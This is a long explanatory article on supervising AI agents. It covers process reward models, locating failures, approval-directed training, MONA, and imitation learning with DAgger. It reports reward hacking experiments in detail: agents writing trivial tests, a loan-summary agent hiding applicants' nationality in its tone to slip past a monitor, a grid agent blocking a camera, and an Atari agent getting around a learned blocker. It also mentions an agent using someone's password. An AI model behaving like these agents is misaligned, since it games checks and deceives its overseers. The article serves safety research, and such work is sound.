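None of these controls would stop an agent from making a coding mistake, such as getting leap years wrong, in a file that the user had asked it to edit. A company needs a separate check for that. OpenAI trained a reviewer that can read a whole code base and run the code, and uses it on every pull request inside the company. OpenAI chose to let the reviewer miss some faults in exchange for fewer false alarms, reasoning that people stop using a tool that raises too many.

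Other researchers have adapted process reward models to agents. *AgentPRM* (2025) scores an action partly by its *promise*, the chance that the agent will eventually succeed after taking it:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = expected final reward after taking action *a* in situation *s*

It combines this with *progress*, the change in the agent's chance of success from one step to the next. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of fixing the date calculation. If it edits the wrong function, the chance drops to 20%. If it then runs a test that exposes the mistake, the chance might rise to 50%. The test is a good step even though the agent is still less likely to succeed than at the start.

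Like labels from rollouts, promise scores can favour an unsound step that happens to lead to success. They also don't reflect whether the agent had permission to act, unless the final reward does. An agent that finds and uses somebody else's password to finish a task has raised its chance of success, so the action could get a high score. A company would still need an approval classifier alongside such a scorer.

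*PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) judges the steps themselves. Its agent answers questions by searching Wikipedia, and each step has to be both logical and supported by what the agent found. For example, the agent might confuse two films with the same title, look up the wrong one, and correctly report where that film's director was born. Its reasoning would follow from the page, but the page would be irrelevant to the question.

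The researchers collected 31,728 trajectories and had a language model label every step and explain each label. Unlike Lightman and colleagues' annotators, the model kept labeling after the first mistake, because an agent that has searched for the wrong thing can search again. The researchers trained a smaller verifier on these labels. They then used the verifier and the quality of the final answers to choose better and worse versions of a step, and trained the agent to prefer the better ones.

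Across five sets of questions, the agent's answers exactly matched the correct ones 34.5% of the time, compared with 32.7% without the verifier's scores. The gain is modest and covers only final answers. It doesn't show how many unsupported steps the training removed, though removing them was the reason for judging steps separately.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

When an agent fails, a developer wants to know where it went wrong. Researchers usually look for the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. A step scorer can suggest a candidate. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), for example, picks the step with the lowest score.

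*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng et al., 2026) first traces which steps used information from earlier ones. In one example, agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. Step 12 retrieved the right table, step 16 overlooked the film in tenth place, and step 19 gave the answer as five instead of six. Tracing the information back from step 19 leads to the mistake at step 16.

They tested their method on two benchmarks. *Who&When* contains 184 failed runs by systems of several agents, and *Who&When Pro* contains runs into which researchers inserted known errors. These are the results with GLM-5.2, the language model that gave the best scores:

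| Method | *Who&When*: exact step | *Who&When*: within three steps | *Who&When Pro*: exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a model the whole record at once | 17.9% | 68.5% | 69.7% |
| Repeatedly halve the record | 31.5% | 60.9% | 64.3% |
| DeFA | 52.7% | 71.7% | 80.3% |

DeFA finds the exact step far more often than the simple methods. But a developer willing to read three steps on either side would do almost as well by giving a model the whole record. Scores also depend heavily on the kind of run. *FALAT* (2026), a slightly older method, found the exact step in 46.0% of the *Who&When* runs from automatically generated systems and 29.1% of those from hand-built systems.

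Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, show how such scores can mislead. In their own tests of agents serving simulated airline and shop customers, a rule that always named the last step as the point of failure was right 67% to 96% of the time. Most of the agents had failed by giving up, and by convention the label marks the point where they gave up. They recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule of this kind. Some published methods still have a clear advantage on other benchmarks when measured this way.

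They also replayed the failed runs to look for an action that had made success impossible. Only 66 of 596 failures, or 11.1%, contained one. In the rest, the agent could still have succeeded when it stopped. This limits per-step approval in general, because a person could correctly approve every action and the task would still fail if the agent stopped too early.

Catching these failures requires a check on the whole run. Naagarajan and Streif compared the agent's internal activity with its activity in runs known to have succeeded. The comparison ranked a failed run as more suspicious than a successful one 79% of the time. A language model that read the record and judged whether the agent had succeeded did no better than chance, because a successful run and an abandoned one can end with the same polite message. When failures are rare, most runs flagged by the comparison will be successful,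 so the researchers suggest using it to decide which runs people should review first.

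## Training an agent on approval so that it can act without it

Sandboxes, classifiers and reviewers check an agent's steps from outside, and must do so for as long as the agent works. Developers could instead train the agent to choose steps that a person would approve, and then let it act without asking for approval.

Paul Christiano proposed *approval-directed agents* in 2014. Before acting, such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer can be absent because the agent needs only a good prediction of the rating. An ordinary goal-directed agent instead takes the action it expects to produce the best result. In chess, an approval-directed agent would play the move it expects its overseer to rate highest, even if it could work out that another move was stronger.

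Christiano expected mistakes to do less damage under this arrangement. If the overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent works carelessly and somebody soon notices, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal pursues that goal as well as it can and has a reason to hide the problem. However, an approval-directed agent acts only on ideas that look good to both the agent and the overseer, so the weaker of the two limits what it can do. The agent might also find actions that the overseer rates highly only because of a misunderstanding.

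Ratings need to reflect how bad a mistake would be. Suppose an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes its overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer rates the best option 1 and every other option 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent crosses. If the overseer always rates a safe detour at least 0.995, the agent takes the detour. Answers to a permission prompt are only yes or no, so an agent trained on those alone would tend to cross.

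### Learning which actions a person would block

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested a simpler arrangement, in which a model learns only which actions to stop. The team used Atari games and defined certain outcomes as catastrophic, such as the agent shooting its own barriers in Space Invaders. For 4.5 hours, a researcher watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the researcher substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. The team then trained an image classifier, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions, and it took over from the researcher for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training.

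In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents learned to play well without a single catastrophe. Agents with no oversight caused more than 10,000 in each game.

The method failed in Road Runner, where a bird runs from a coyote and the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. An agent can score more by dying at the right moment, because it then replays the first level, where points come more easily than on the second. An early Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, however, the agent learned to get itself killed by waiting for the coyote in the top right corner of the screen, which presumably looked unlike anything in the Blocker's training data. Its death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it. Deaths then fell to one per 10,000 frames,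 one-fiftieth of the rate without oversight.

The Blocker had to stay in place after the person left, because the agent still attempted a catastrophic action about once in 100 games, even after mastering Pong. Catastrophes had become so rare in its experience that it kept losing what it had learned about how bad they were. The attempts stopped only when the researchers froze its learning and made it always take its top-rated action.

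Saunders and colleagues also estimated how much human time the method needs:

time = seconds per judgement × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

For Pong, this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about four and a half hours. The agent was a beginner that attempted a catastrophe every 166 observations. An agent that already avoided them might attempt one every 100,000, and a person would have to watch it for 110 days to collect the same 120 examples. The better an agent behaves, the longer it takes to learn what a person would block. Developers of coding agents face the same problem when people approve 97% of prompts. One remedy the researchers suggested is an agent that seeks out catastrophes early in training, which would produce more examples per hour.

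Robotics researchers are still working on this handover. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an intervention agent that learns when to take over from a robot, what correction to make and when to hand back control. A person can still take over if needed.

### Rewarding a step without waiting for its results

The Blocker didn't remove the Road Runner agent's incentive to die. Dying still earned more points later, so training kept reinforcing any way past the Blocker. In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tried to remove the incentive itself.

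Their target is *multi-step reward hacking*, which takes at least two steps, neither of them enough alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it trains the agent to choose the action with the highest value of

reward now + expected future reward

MONA replaces the second term:

immediate reward + overseer's forecast of the action's usefulness

The overseer's approval of each step is a forecast of whether that step will help. Rewards that arrive later never count towards an earlier step. The agent can still learn long plans because the forecast looks ahead, but the overseer has to see why each step would help.

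In one of their experiments, an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program, which earns reward for passing those tests. The test-writing score counts for a tenth as much as the score for the program. With invented scores, the choice between thorough and trivial tests looks like this:

| Tests the agent writes | Score for the tests | Expected score for the program | Ordinary objective | MONA's objective for this step |
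|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.095 | 0.60 | 0.695 | 0.095 |
| Trivial | 0.090 | 1.00 | 1.090 | 0.090 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they make it easy to write a program that passes. Under MONA, the program's score affects only how the agent writes programs, and training slightly favours thorough tests.

Process supervision doesn't usually work this way. Developers who reward individual steps generally still train the model to maximise the sum of those rewards, so an early step can earn credit for making later rewards easier to get. Uesato and colleagues' argument about nudging users' tastes depends on removing that credit, and MONA requires this during training.

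### Trivial tests, hidden nationalities and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues ran three experiments. In the two with language models, ordinary training and MONA used the same scores for each step and differed only in how they treated later rewards.

The test-writing experiment trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on 649 short Python problems, for which the model wrote tests and then a program. A fixed copy of the model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but it was not instructed to check whether they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training produced tests that were correct but easy to satisfy, for example because every expected output was the same, and programs that did little more than pass them. The measured reward was high, but the programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The agent trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

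This depended on the scorer preferring good tests at least slightly. In the 2025 podcast interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan asked Lindner, one of MONA's developers, why trivial tests wouldn't score just as well. Lindner thought the scoring model was probably somewhat biased towards more comprehensive tests, despite its instructions. The team never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone. Lindner argued that a human overseer would likewise find odd tests suspicious without knowing what was wrong with them. That is plausible for crude tricks, but a more capable agent's preparations may not look odd.

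In the loan experiment, the agent first summarised an application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any hint of the applicant's nationality in the summary. In the constructed data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The agent scored +1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, so it could average at most 0.4 if it ignored nationality.

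The ordinarily trained agent beat the best score possible without using nationality, while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to signal an applicant's nationality through the tone of its summaries. One applicant, a teacher, earned $61,468 and spent $61,113. The summary presented her finances favourably when the application said she was Welsh, but dwelt on how little money she had left when only her nationality was changed to English. Across the applications, changing only the nationality greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score but did not affect the MONA agent's, which was roughly the best possible without using nationality.

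The result also shows how a monitor can make a model harder to supervise. If a developer penalises what the monitor detects while rewarding the final outcome, training can favour whatever the monitor misses. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to breeding resistant bacteria with a weak antibiotic. OpenAI avoids grading its models' chains of thought for a similar reason.

The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score with both. With ordinary training, the agent usually learned to block the camera, while with MONA it pushed in a single box. When the researchers started MONA from an agent that always blocked the camera, the agent unlearned that behavior.

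The researchers also varied how far ahead the grid agent planned. Planning further ahead generally made it better at the task but eventually led it to the hack. With noisier approval, the agent had to plan further ahead to do well, but they could still find a distance that gave good results without hacking.

These demonstrations are small. Both language-model tasks had only two steps, Gemini 1.5 Flash is now an old model, and the researchers had to tell it to be a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. Lindner told Filan that the team had hoped for highly realistic demonstrations but hadn't achieved them, partly because training language models over many steps was still difficult when they began. There appears to be no published test of MONA on a larger model.

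### When approval depends on the outcome

MONA still needs someone to approve the steps during training. A developer might automate this by having a fixed model finish the task from each step and using the final score as the approval. The agent would then never receive credit for its own future rewards, so the method might seem to keep MONA's protection.

Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loan applications, and reward hacking returned. After the agent wrote a summary, a frozen model made the loan decision, and they used the score for that decision as the summary's approval. A neutral summary could score at most 0.4 on average, while one that revealed nationality could score up to 1. The agent learned to hint at nationality through the summary's tone, and the hint influenced the frozen model's decisions.

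This is a reason not to use the most easily produced step labels as approval. Farquhar and colleagues include *Math-Shepherd*'s rollout labels among the methods they rule out, and *AgentPRM*'s promise scores have the same problem. Both credit any step that raises the measured outcome, including the first half of a hack. Training a verifier on these labels doesn't remove the problem, because the verifier learns to predict them.

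The evidence comes from one experiment on a two-step task, but the cause of the failure isn't specific to that task. The failure matters less in mathematics, where a known answer is hard to tamper with, than in tasks where an agent can influence how people or programs measure its success.

Automated approval is still possible, as long as it comes from judging the step and not from seeing what followed. A model can read a proposed action and assess its merits, or learn to predict how people would rate it. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of options, which they order roughly from safest to least safe:

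| How the overseer decides on the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this action | Rules out plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | The overseer may misjudge the action |
| Asks a prediction market or research team | Forecasters may see that reward will be high without saying that the route is a hack |
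| Finishes the task in a simulator and scores the result | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator and scores the result | The agent can learn any hack that works in the simulator |
| Scores the result in the real world | This is the same as ordinary training |

They expect the second option to be the right one in many cases, and their main language-model experiments used approval of that kind.

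An overseer who approves steps by forecasting their outcomes can still reward a harmful plan. Richard Ngo gave the example of an overseer who reads the first paragraph of a book by an AI and approves it because they expect the finished book to sell well, without realising that it would sell because it was effective propaganda. Filan observed that an overseer who can't foresee the payoff won't approve the step for that reason, and one who sees the whole scheme will reject it. The danger arises when the overseer can foresee the payoff but not how the agent would get it. Lindner thought this combination unlikely when a person thinks a plan through, but agreed that it could happen with a prediction market. It could also happen when an agent proposes to set up another program to pursue a target, because the overseer may correctly expect the program to hit the target without knowing how.

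### Learning the approver

The grid experiment used exact approval, which the researchers calculated from a policy that already solved the task properly. Nobody has such a policy for real work, so the approver would usually have to be a learned model. Heath (2026) made a first attempt at this on the same grid in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*.

Heath trained two simple classifiers, one to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and the other to predict whether it would lead to the hack. The approval was the first prediction minus the second. The table compares the best run with results that the original team had released:

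| | Ordinary training | MONA with exact approval | MONA with the best learned approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked the camera and hacked the reward | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Did the task as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | About 1 million | About 1 million | 1,536 |

The learned approver prevented hacking, but the agent also failed the task about 88% of the time. An agent that can barely push a box into a hole is unlikely to discover that it should block the camera first. Since a game can last 50 steps, 1,536 steps amount to only about 30 full-length games. With more training, the agent might have become competent or might have learned to hack. Heath acknowledges both possibilities and notes that most of the pilot results each come from a single run.

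The two agents had such different amounts of training that the drop from 99.9% to 11.9% doesn't show how much performance is lost by using a learned approver. A useful comparison would require training agents with exact and learned approval for a million steps each and repeating each run several times.

Even in a longer run, the approver would start with information about the hack it has to prevent, because Heath's second classifier predicts hacking directly. But MONA is supposed to help when the overseer can't recognise the hack. A harder test would be to train the approver only on people's opinions of individual moves and check whether the agent still left the camera alone.

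### What the agent gives up

MONA's developers accept that it can make an agent perform worse, and use AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol as an example. In the second game, AlphaGo played a move, now known as "Move 37", that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained on experts' approval would probably not have learned to play it.

The loss may be smaller than this suggests, because people can often recognise a good idea that they wouldn't have had. Lindner told Filan that he regularly sees research proposals he would never have come up with but can tell are worth pursuing. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do after each action, a perfectly trained agent gets at least as much reward on the task as the expert. Filan proposed a direct test, in which a Go program would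 be trained on a good amateur's judgement to see how far it surpassed that amateur.

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made a stronger version of the objection to essentially the same idea, by then called process-based supervision. He agreed that this method removes the reward for harmful schemes whose benefits come later. But he thought an agent trained this way might be unable to do much of value, because its only learned goal would be to make its next step look good to an auditor.

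Byrnes imagined an AI that is designing an aeroplane and proposes to ask a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. This might be the right question, but an auditor who hasn't followed the design can't tell. To train the agent well, the auditor would have to pick this proposal out of a thousand that look equally sensible, and might need to redo much of the project first. Information-gathering steps would be the hardest to judge, because their value often depends on hunches that are hard to explain.

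An overseer can get some of the missing context from the project's records, AI assistants or the agent's own explanation. MONA allows all of these, and the overseer can take a long time over each judgement because the work happens in training. But if the agent explains itself, training also rewards it for being persuasive. The existing experiments can't show how serious Byrnes's objection is, because a task with two steps has almost no history for an overseer to miss.

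He also doubted that training on approval would prevent an agent from forming long-term aims of its own. To predict an auditor's verdict, the agent has to predict the consequences the auditor has in mind, and it might come to care about them. In an unfamiliar situation, it could then act on them before anyone corrected it. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA removes an incentive but does not guarantee how the agent will behave. Their grid agent did unlearn an existing hack, but it was far too simple to behave well in training while waiting for a chance to misbehave. This matters a great deal if the agent is meant to act without approval after training.

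In January 2025, the researchers who proposed MONA advised against using it for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring instead. They made an exception for cases where a developer can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and doesn't trust the monitor to find them. Agents have since become much more capable, so more projects may now fall under that exception.

### How large a step to approve

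MONA does not prevent hacks that fit inside one step. In the test-writing experiment, the agent sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected output without solving the problem. The researchers discouraged this with a penalty on long programs. Flattering a user in a single reply is another single-step hack. Lindner argues that an agent has fewer ways to mislead its overseer in one step than in ten, so these hacks should be easier to find and fix.

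That argument holds only if the steps are small enough. An agent could complete almost any hack within a week-long step. But if each step is a single click, the overseer has to judge an enormous number of them, many of which will mean little in isolation. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that an overseer can evaluate accurately, provided it is too small, by a safe margin, for the agent to do unacceptable damage. Lindner suggested, for example, letting an agent work for an hour and then judging its approach, instead of waiting a day for the finished result.

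In the grid, the researchers could see how many steps a hack took. When blocking the camera took three boxes instead of one, the agent could plan further ahead without learning to block it. A developer training a real agent won't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, and so has to guess cautiously how far ahead the agent can safely plan. In the example of the programmer with old branches, one delete command is enough to cause harm, so an agent trained this way would still need a permission rule or an approval classifier when it works.

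Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, use reward to improve a model's written instructions instead of changing its weights. This could also help with single-step hacks. In environments with exploitable rewards, the improved instructions described the hacks in readable language. Deleting those passages improved the model's behavior and kept legitimate performance gains. A person can then review one set of instructions instead of thousands of steps, although the instructions won't reveal a bad habit already in the model's weights.

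## Whether validated reasoning stays sound without approval

People can only validate a sample of what an AI system will eventually do. The rest depends on transfer, which can mean four different things:

| Transfer | What people validated | What they then rely on |
|---|---|---|
| To new subjects | Steps in algebra | Steps in a legal argument |
| To harder problems | School exercises | Olympiad proofs |
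| From judging to doing | The model's verdicts on proposed deletions | The deletions it chooses itself |
| From supervised to unsupervised work | Short tasks in which a person corrected mistakes | Long tasks that nobody watches |

Success at one says little about the others. A verifier might cope well with harder algebra and still be useless on contracts.

### New subjects

Lightman and colleagues tried their step verifier, which they had trained on PRM800K's human labels, on 234 questions from recent American exams. A model wrote 100 solutions to each question, and each method picked an answer:

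| Exam | Step verifier | Verifier trained on final answers | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculus (45 questions) | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| Chemistry (60) | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| Physics (45) | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| Mathematics competitions (84) | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The step verifier got about 27 more questions right than the majority vote, and 17 of those came from the mathematics competitions, which most resemble its training data. The chemistry and physics questions also involve a lot of calculation. The result shows that the verifier can handle unfamiliar questions and subjects fairly close to its training data.

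*VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested mathematics-trained verifiers on college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, with up to 150 questions in each. The verifiers' scores were used to weight a vote among 16 solutions. One verifier trained on PRM800K improved on an ordinary majority vote by 4.8 percentage points in mathematics, 2.9 in physics and 2.0 in chemistry, but by only 0.35 in law, 0.34 in philosophy and 0.20 in history. With so few questions, the last three gains are indistinguishable from zero.

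Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned a mathematics verifier on about 84,000 solutions from all 14 subjects, including those missing from its earlier training, and its advantage over majority voting in law rose from 1.3% to 7.9%. A language model, which was given the correct answers, labelled the steps in these solutions. When the researchers checked a small sample by hand, they agreed with 83% of its "all correct" verdicts and 70% of its "contains an error" verdicts. Without the correct answers and the written definitions of good and bad steps, agreement on the "all correct" verdicts fell to 7%. The labeller evidently needed a lot of help to recognise sound reasoning outside mathematics, and in much legal work nobody can supply a correct answer.

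Verifiers transfer more easily from mathematics to computer code. *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (2025) reports that verifiers trained on mathematics did about as well at choosing between programs as verifiers trained on code. An earlier paper, *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), found less consistent results. Its step verifiers had step labels only for mathematics, where they always beat verifiers trained on final answers. On programming problems, the smaller step verifier did better than its final-answer counterpart and the larger one did worse. On graduate science questions, the results were reversed.

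Step labels may lose their advantage outside mathematics even when the training covers the relevant subjects. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, trained four types of verifier on 14 subjects and also tested them on medical and legal exams. In mathematics, simple verifiers that scored each step beat those that scored whole solutions, but across the wider range of subjects the two performed similarly. The most reliable type wrote an analysis of the whole solution and gave one verdict, while a version that wrote a verdict on every step was not competitive.

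The researchers blame noisy step labels and long solutions. If a verifier wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, and rejects any solution containing a rejected step, it accepts 82% of correct ten-step solutions but only 36% of correct fifty-step ones. It will also reject a solution that contains an error corrected in a later step, as solutions from recent models often do.

In law and medicine, these studies measured only how often a verifier picked the right final answer. As in mathematics, picking the right answer is weak evidence that a verifier can find a bad step.

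### Harder problems

People would not need to understand hard problems if they could label easy ones and trust the resulting verifier on the hard ones. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested this idea on MATH competition problems, which have five difficulty levels. They trained verifiers on levels 1 to 3 and used them to score solutions at all five levels. The system had only the questions for levels 4 and 5.

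The researchers reasoned that checking a solution is easier than producing one, so a verifier's skill should carry over to harder problems better than a solver's. The results supported this. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate solutions to easy problems got 30.0% of the test problems right, and one trained to imitate solutions at every level got 31.4%. A model trained further with rewards from a verifier for easy problems reached 34.0%. A larger model reached 52.5% when the verifier helped to choose among 1,024 solutions.

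This was encouraging in 2024, but the jump from level 3 to level 5 of one competition dataset is modest, and models produced some of the "human" solutions and step labels in the experiments. Sun and colleagues also judged their verifiers mainly by the answers they helped pick, and explicitly not by their accuracy on individual steps.

Work since then has been less encouraging, though most of it tests models that solve problems. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ranked questions by how thousands of language models had done on them. They used a formula from educational testing:

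chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(*ability* − *difficulty*))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. If its ability is two units higher, the chance is 88%. Fitting the formula to all the results at once gives a difficulty for every question and an ability for every model. The researchers then divided each of six sets of questions into ten bands by difficulty, fine-tuned models on one band and tested them on the others. Fine-tuning helped most on neighbouring bands. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and on distant bands some models did worse than without fine-tuning.

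They also found that people are poor judges of what a model will find hard. In MATH, the number of reasoning steps in a solution had almost no correlation (−0.08) with how difficult the problem was for models. This is a problem for any plan to have people label the easy cases, because the cases that look easy to them may range from easy to hard for the model.

Two studies of reinforcement learning had different results on whether training on easier problems helps models solve harder ones. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on small graph problems improved results on larger ones with every method except plain fine-tuning. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), models trained on easier problems did not improve on harder ones, while those trained on the hardest problems could also solve the easy ones. The difference may be partly due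 to what counts as "harder" in each study. A larger graph needs more rounds of a procedure the model already knows, while other harder problems may need an idea that never came up in training.

Verifiers have done badly when the problems became much harder. Some models that scored above 60% on *ProcessBench* scored below 20% on the olympiad solutions in *Hard2Verify*, where PhD-level mathematicians had marked the steps. The solutions also differed in other ways, including who wrote them, so the drop can't be attributed to difficulty alone. Training on Lean's labels later improved a small verifier on *Hard2Verify*, so some of the loss is recoverable. But a company that had tested its verifier on *ProcessBench* and then used it on research-level proofs would have trusted it far too much.

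### From judging to doing

A model that has learned which steps people accept might be expected to take better steps itself. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, found that this can happen in mathematics. They trained three small Qwen models in two ways. One copy of each earned reward for solving problems. The other only judged solutions:

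1. The model writes several solutions to each problem.
2. A program marks each one right or wrong by its final answer.
3. The researchers discard problems on which every solution was wrong, and select equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.
4. The model sees each selected solution and says whether it is correct. It earns reward only for a correct verdict.

The copies that had only practised judging solved about as many new problems as the others, and wrote much less while doing so:

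| Model size | Accuracy after training to solve | Accuracy after training to judge | Words and symbols per solution (tokens), solve / judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 / 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 / 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 / 1,152 |

Training to judge did worse than training to solve on some problem sets, though the averages don't show this. On the 2025 problems from a national American competition, one of the hardest sets, the largest model scored 18.1% after training to solve and 11.7% after training to judge.

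Training the models to solve problems helped them judge another model's solutions much less than training them to judge did. Training to solve raised the smallest model's judging accuracy only from 45.6% to 46.0% and lowered the middle-sized model's from 59.8% to 55.2%, while training to judge raised these to 62.3% and 65.7%. Developers therefore should not assume that a model that gets better at a task also gets better at checking it.

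The labels covered final answers, so the experiment does not show that learning to judge steps makes a model's steps sounder. Judging a mathematical answer also involves much of the work of solving the problem. To decide whether 17 × 23 is 391, a model has to work out the product or something close to it, so training it to judge probably gives it practice at solving.

An agent can learn to recognise that a deletion exceeds its instructions without gaining any reason not to make it. Kim and colleagues' chess models often recommended a move that was not the best by their own figures, which is a small example of a model's choices not matching its judgements. A developer who trains an agent to recognise unauthorised actions would therefore have to test separately whether it stops taking them.

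### Mistakes that nobody corrects

A company that trains an agent on steps people have approved is using a form of *imitation learning*, in which a learner copies an expert's choices. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed why a learner that looks accurate in training can fail badly when it works alone. Suppose it makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters. Over a task of *T* steps, its extra cost compared with the expert can be as large as

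*T*²ε

if a bad step costs at most 1. The learner has *T* chances to slip, and each slip can take it somewhere the expert never went, where it may get all the remaining steps wrong.

For example, suppose an agent works on two branches of a project. Each instruction tells it to stay on its current branch or switch, and it relies on its own last note to know where it is. It misreads one instruction in a thousand. If a person corrects every mistake at once, the agent will be wrong on about one step in a thousand. If nobody does, one slip leaves it on the wrong branch until a second slip happens to put it back. The expected number of wrong steps is then

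*T*/2 + 1/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(*T*+1)) / 4ε

This formula comes from a similar example by Kääriäinen (2006), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, use to show that the growth can really be quadratic. With ε at 0.001, it gives:

| Steps | Wrong steps if somebody corrects each mistake | Wrong steps if nobody does |
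|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 |

A 100-step task has almost a hundred times as many wrong steps as a 10-step task. The growth slows beyond 100 steps because the agent is, on average, wrong at most half the time.

Removing a reviewer who seems to catch very little could make long tasks much worse. Anthropic's testers caught about 14% of dangerous commands. If a reviewer had a 14% chance of noticing the wrong branch at each step, independently of the last, a slip would last about seven steps, and a 1,000-step task would have about seven wrong steps instead of 284. This estimate assumes that the reviewer does not overlook the same mistake every time and that returning to the right branch undoes the harm.

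Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's method, *DAgger* (short for "dataset aggregation", and usually dated to its 2011 conference), collects the missing lessons:

1. The expert does the task, and the learner trains on the expert's choices.
2. The learner does the task itself, and goes wrong in its own way.
3. The expert says what the right choice would have been in each situation the learner reached.
4. The researchers add these answers to all the earlier data and retrain the learner, then repeat from step 2.

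The extra cost now grows roughly as

*uT*ε

where ε is the error rate in situations the learner itself reaches, and *u* is the most that one wrong step can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. In the two-branch example an expert would switch back immediately, so *u* is about 1 and a 1,000-step task has about one wrong step. When an agent has deleted the only copy of something, no expert can recover it. In that case *u* can be as large as *T*, and the guarantee is no better than before.

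Ross and colleagues tested this on a racing game with a track that floats in space. A learner that only imitated a person's laps kept falling off no matter how many laps it saw, because the person rarely went near the edge and so never showed how to get back. With DAgger, the learner stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 steering decisions each. In a Super Mario game, the learner that only imitated often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert it copied always jumped well before reaching them.

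The quadratic growth is a worst case. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that plain imitation can achieve linear growth if the learner trains with the logarithmic loss, which is standard for language models, and uses the same policy at every step. The expert must also always make the same choice in the same situation, and the learner must be capable of copying the expert exactly. Under these conditions DAgger has no general advantage. People do not choose that consistently, and a small model may be unable to copy a large one, so it is doubtful how far the result applies to agents. Foster and colleagues still expect that correcting the learner often helps in practice.

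Experiments with coding agents support that. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found that as a task went on, the situations a weaker model reached grew less like those a stronger model reached. The researchers had the weaker model start each task and the stronger one take over at a random point. In one run, the weaker model spent 29 turns failing to find a bug before the stronger one found and fixed it. The researchers kept the runs that passed the software's tests and trained only on the stronger model's part. Compared with plain imitation, training this way led a small model to fix 14% more real software bugs and a larger one to fix 13% more.

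Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stayed closer to the original method. They randomly chose whether the learner or a stronger model acted at each turn, and reduced the stronger model's share over time. The stronger model also recorded what it would have done at every turn. On the same kind of bug-fixing test, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 27.3% of tasks, up from 22.9% with plain imitation, and an 8-billion-parameter model solved 29.8%, up from 23.4%. Late in training, the learner's choices began to drift away from the stronger model's again with plain imitation, but not with DAgger.

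In both studies the corrector was a stronger model. A person in that role would have a lot of work, since DAgger needs the correct action for every situation the learner reaches. An ordinary permission prompt records only yes or no, not the correct action. A log in which people approved 97% of the steps contains few examples of how to recover from a bad one.

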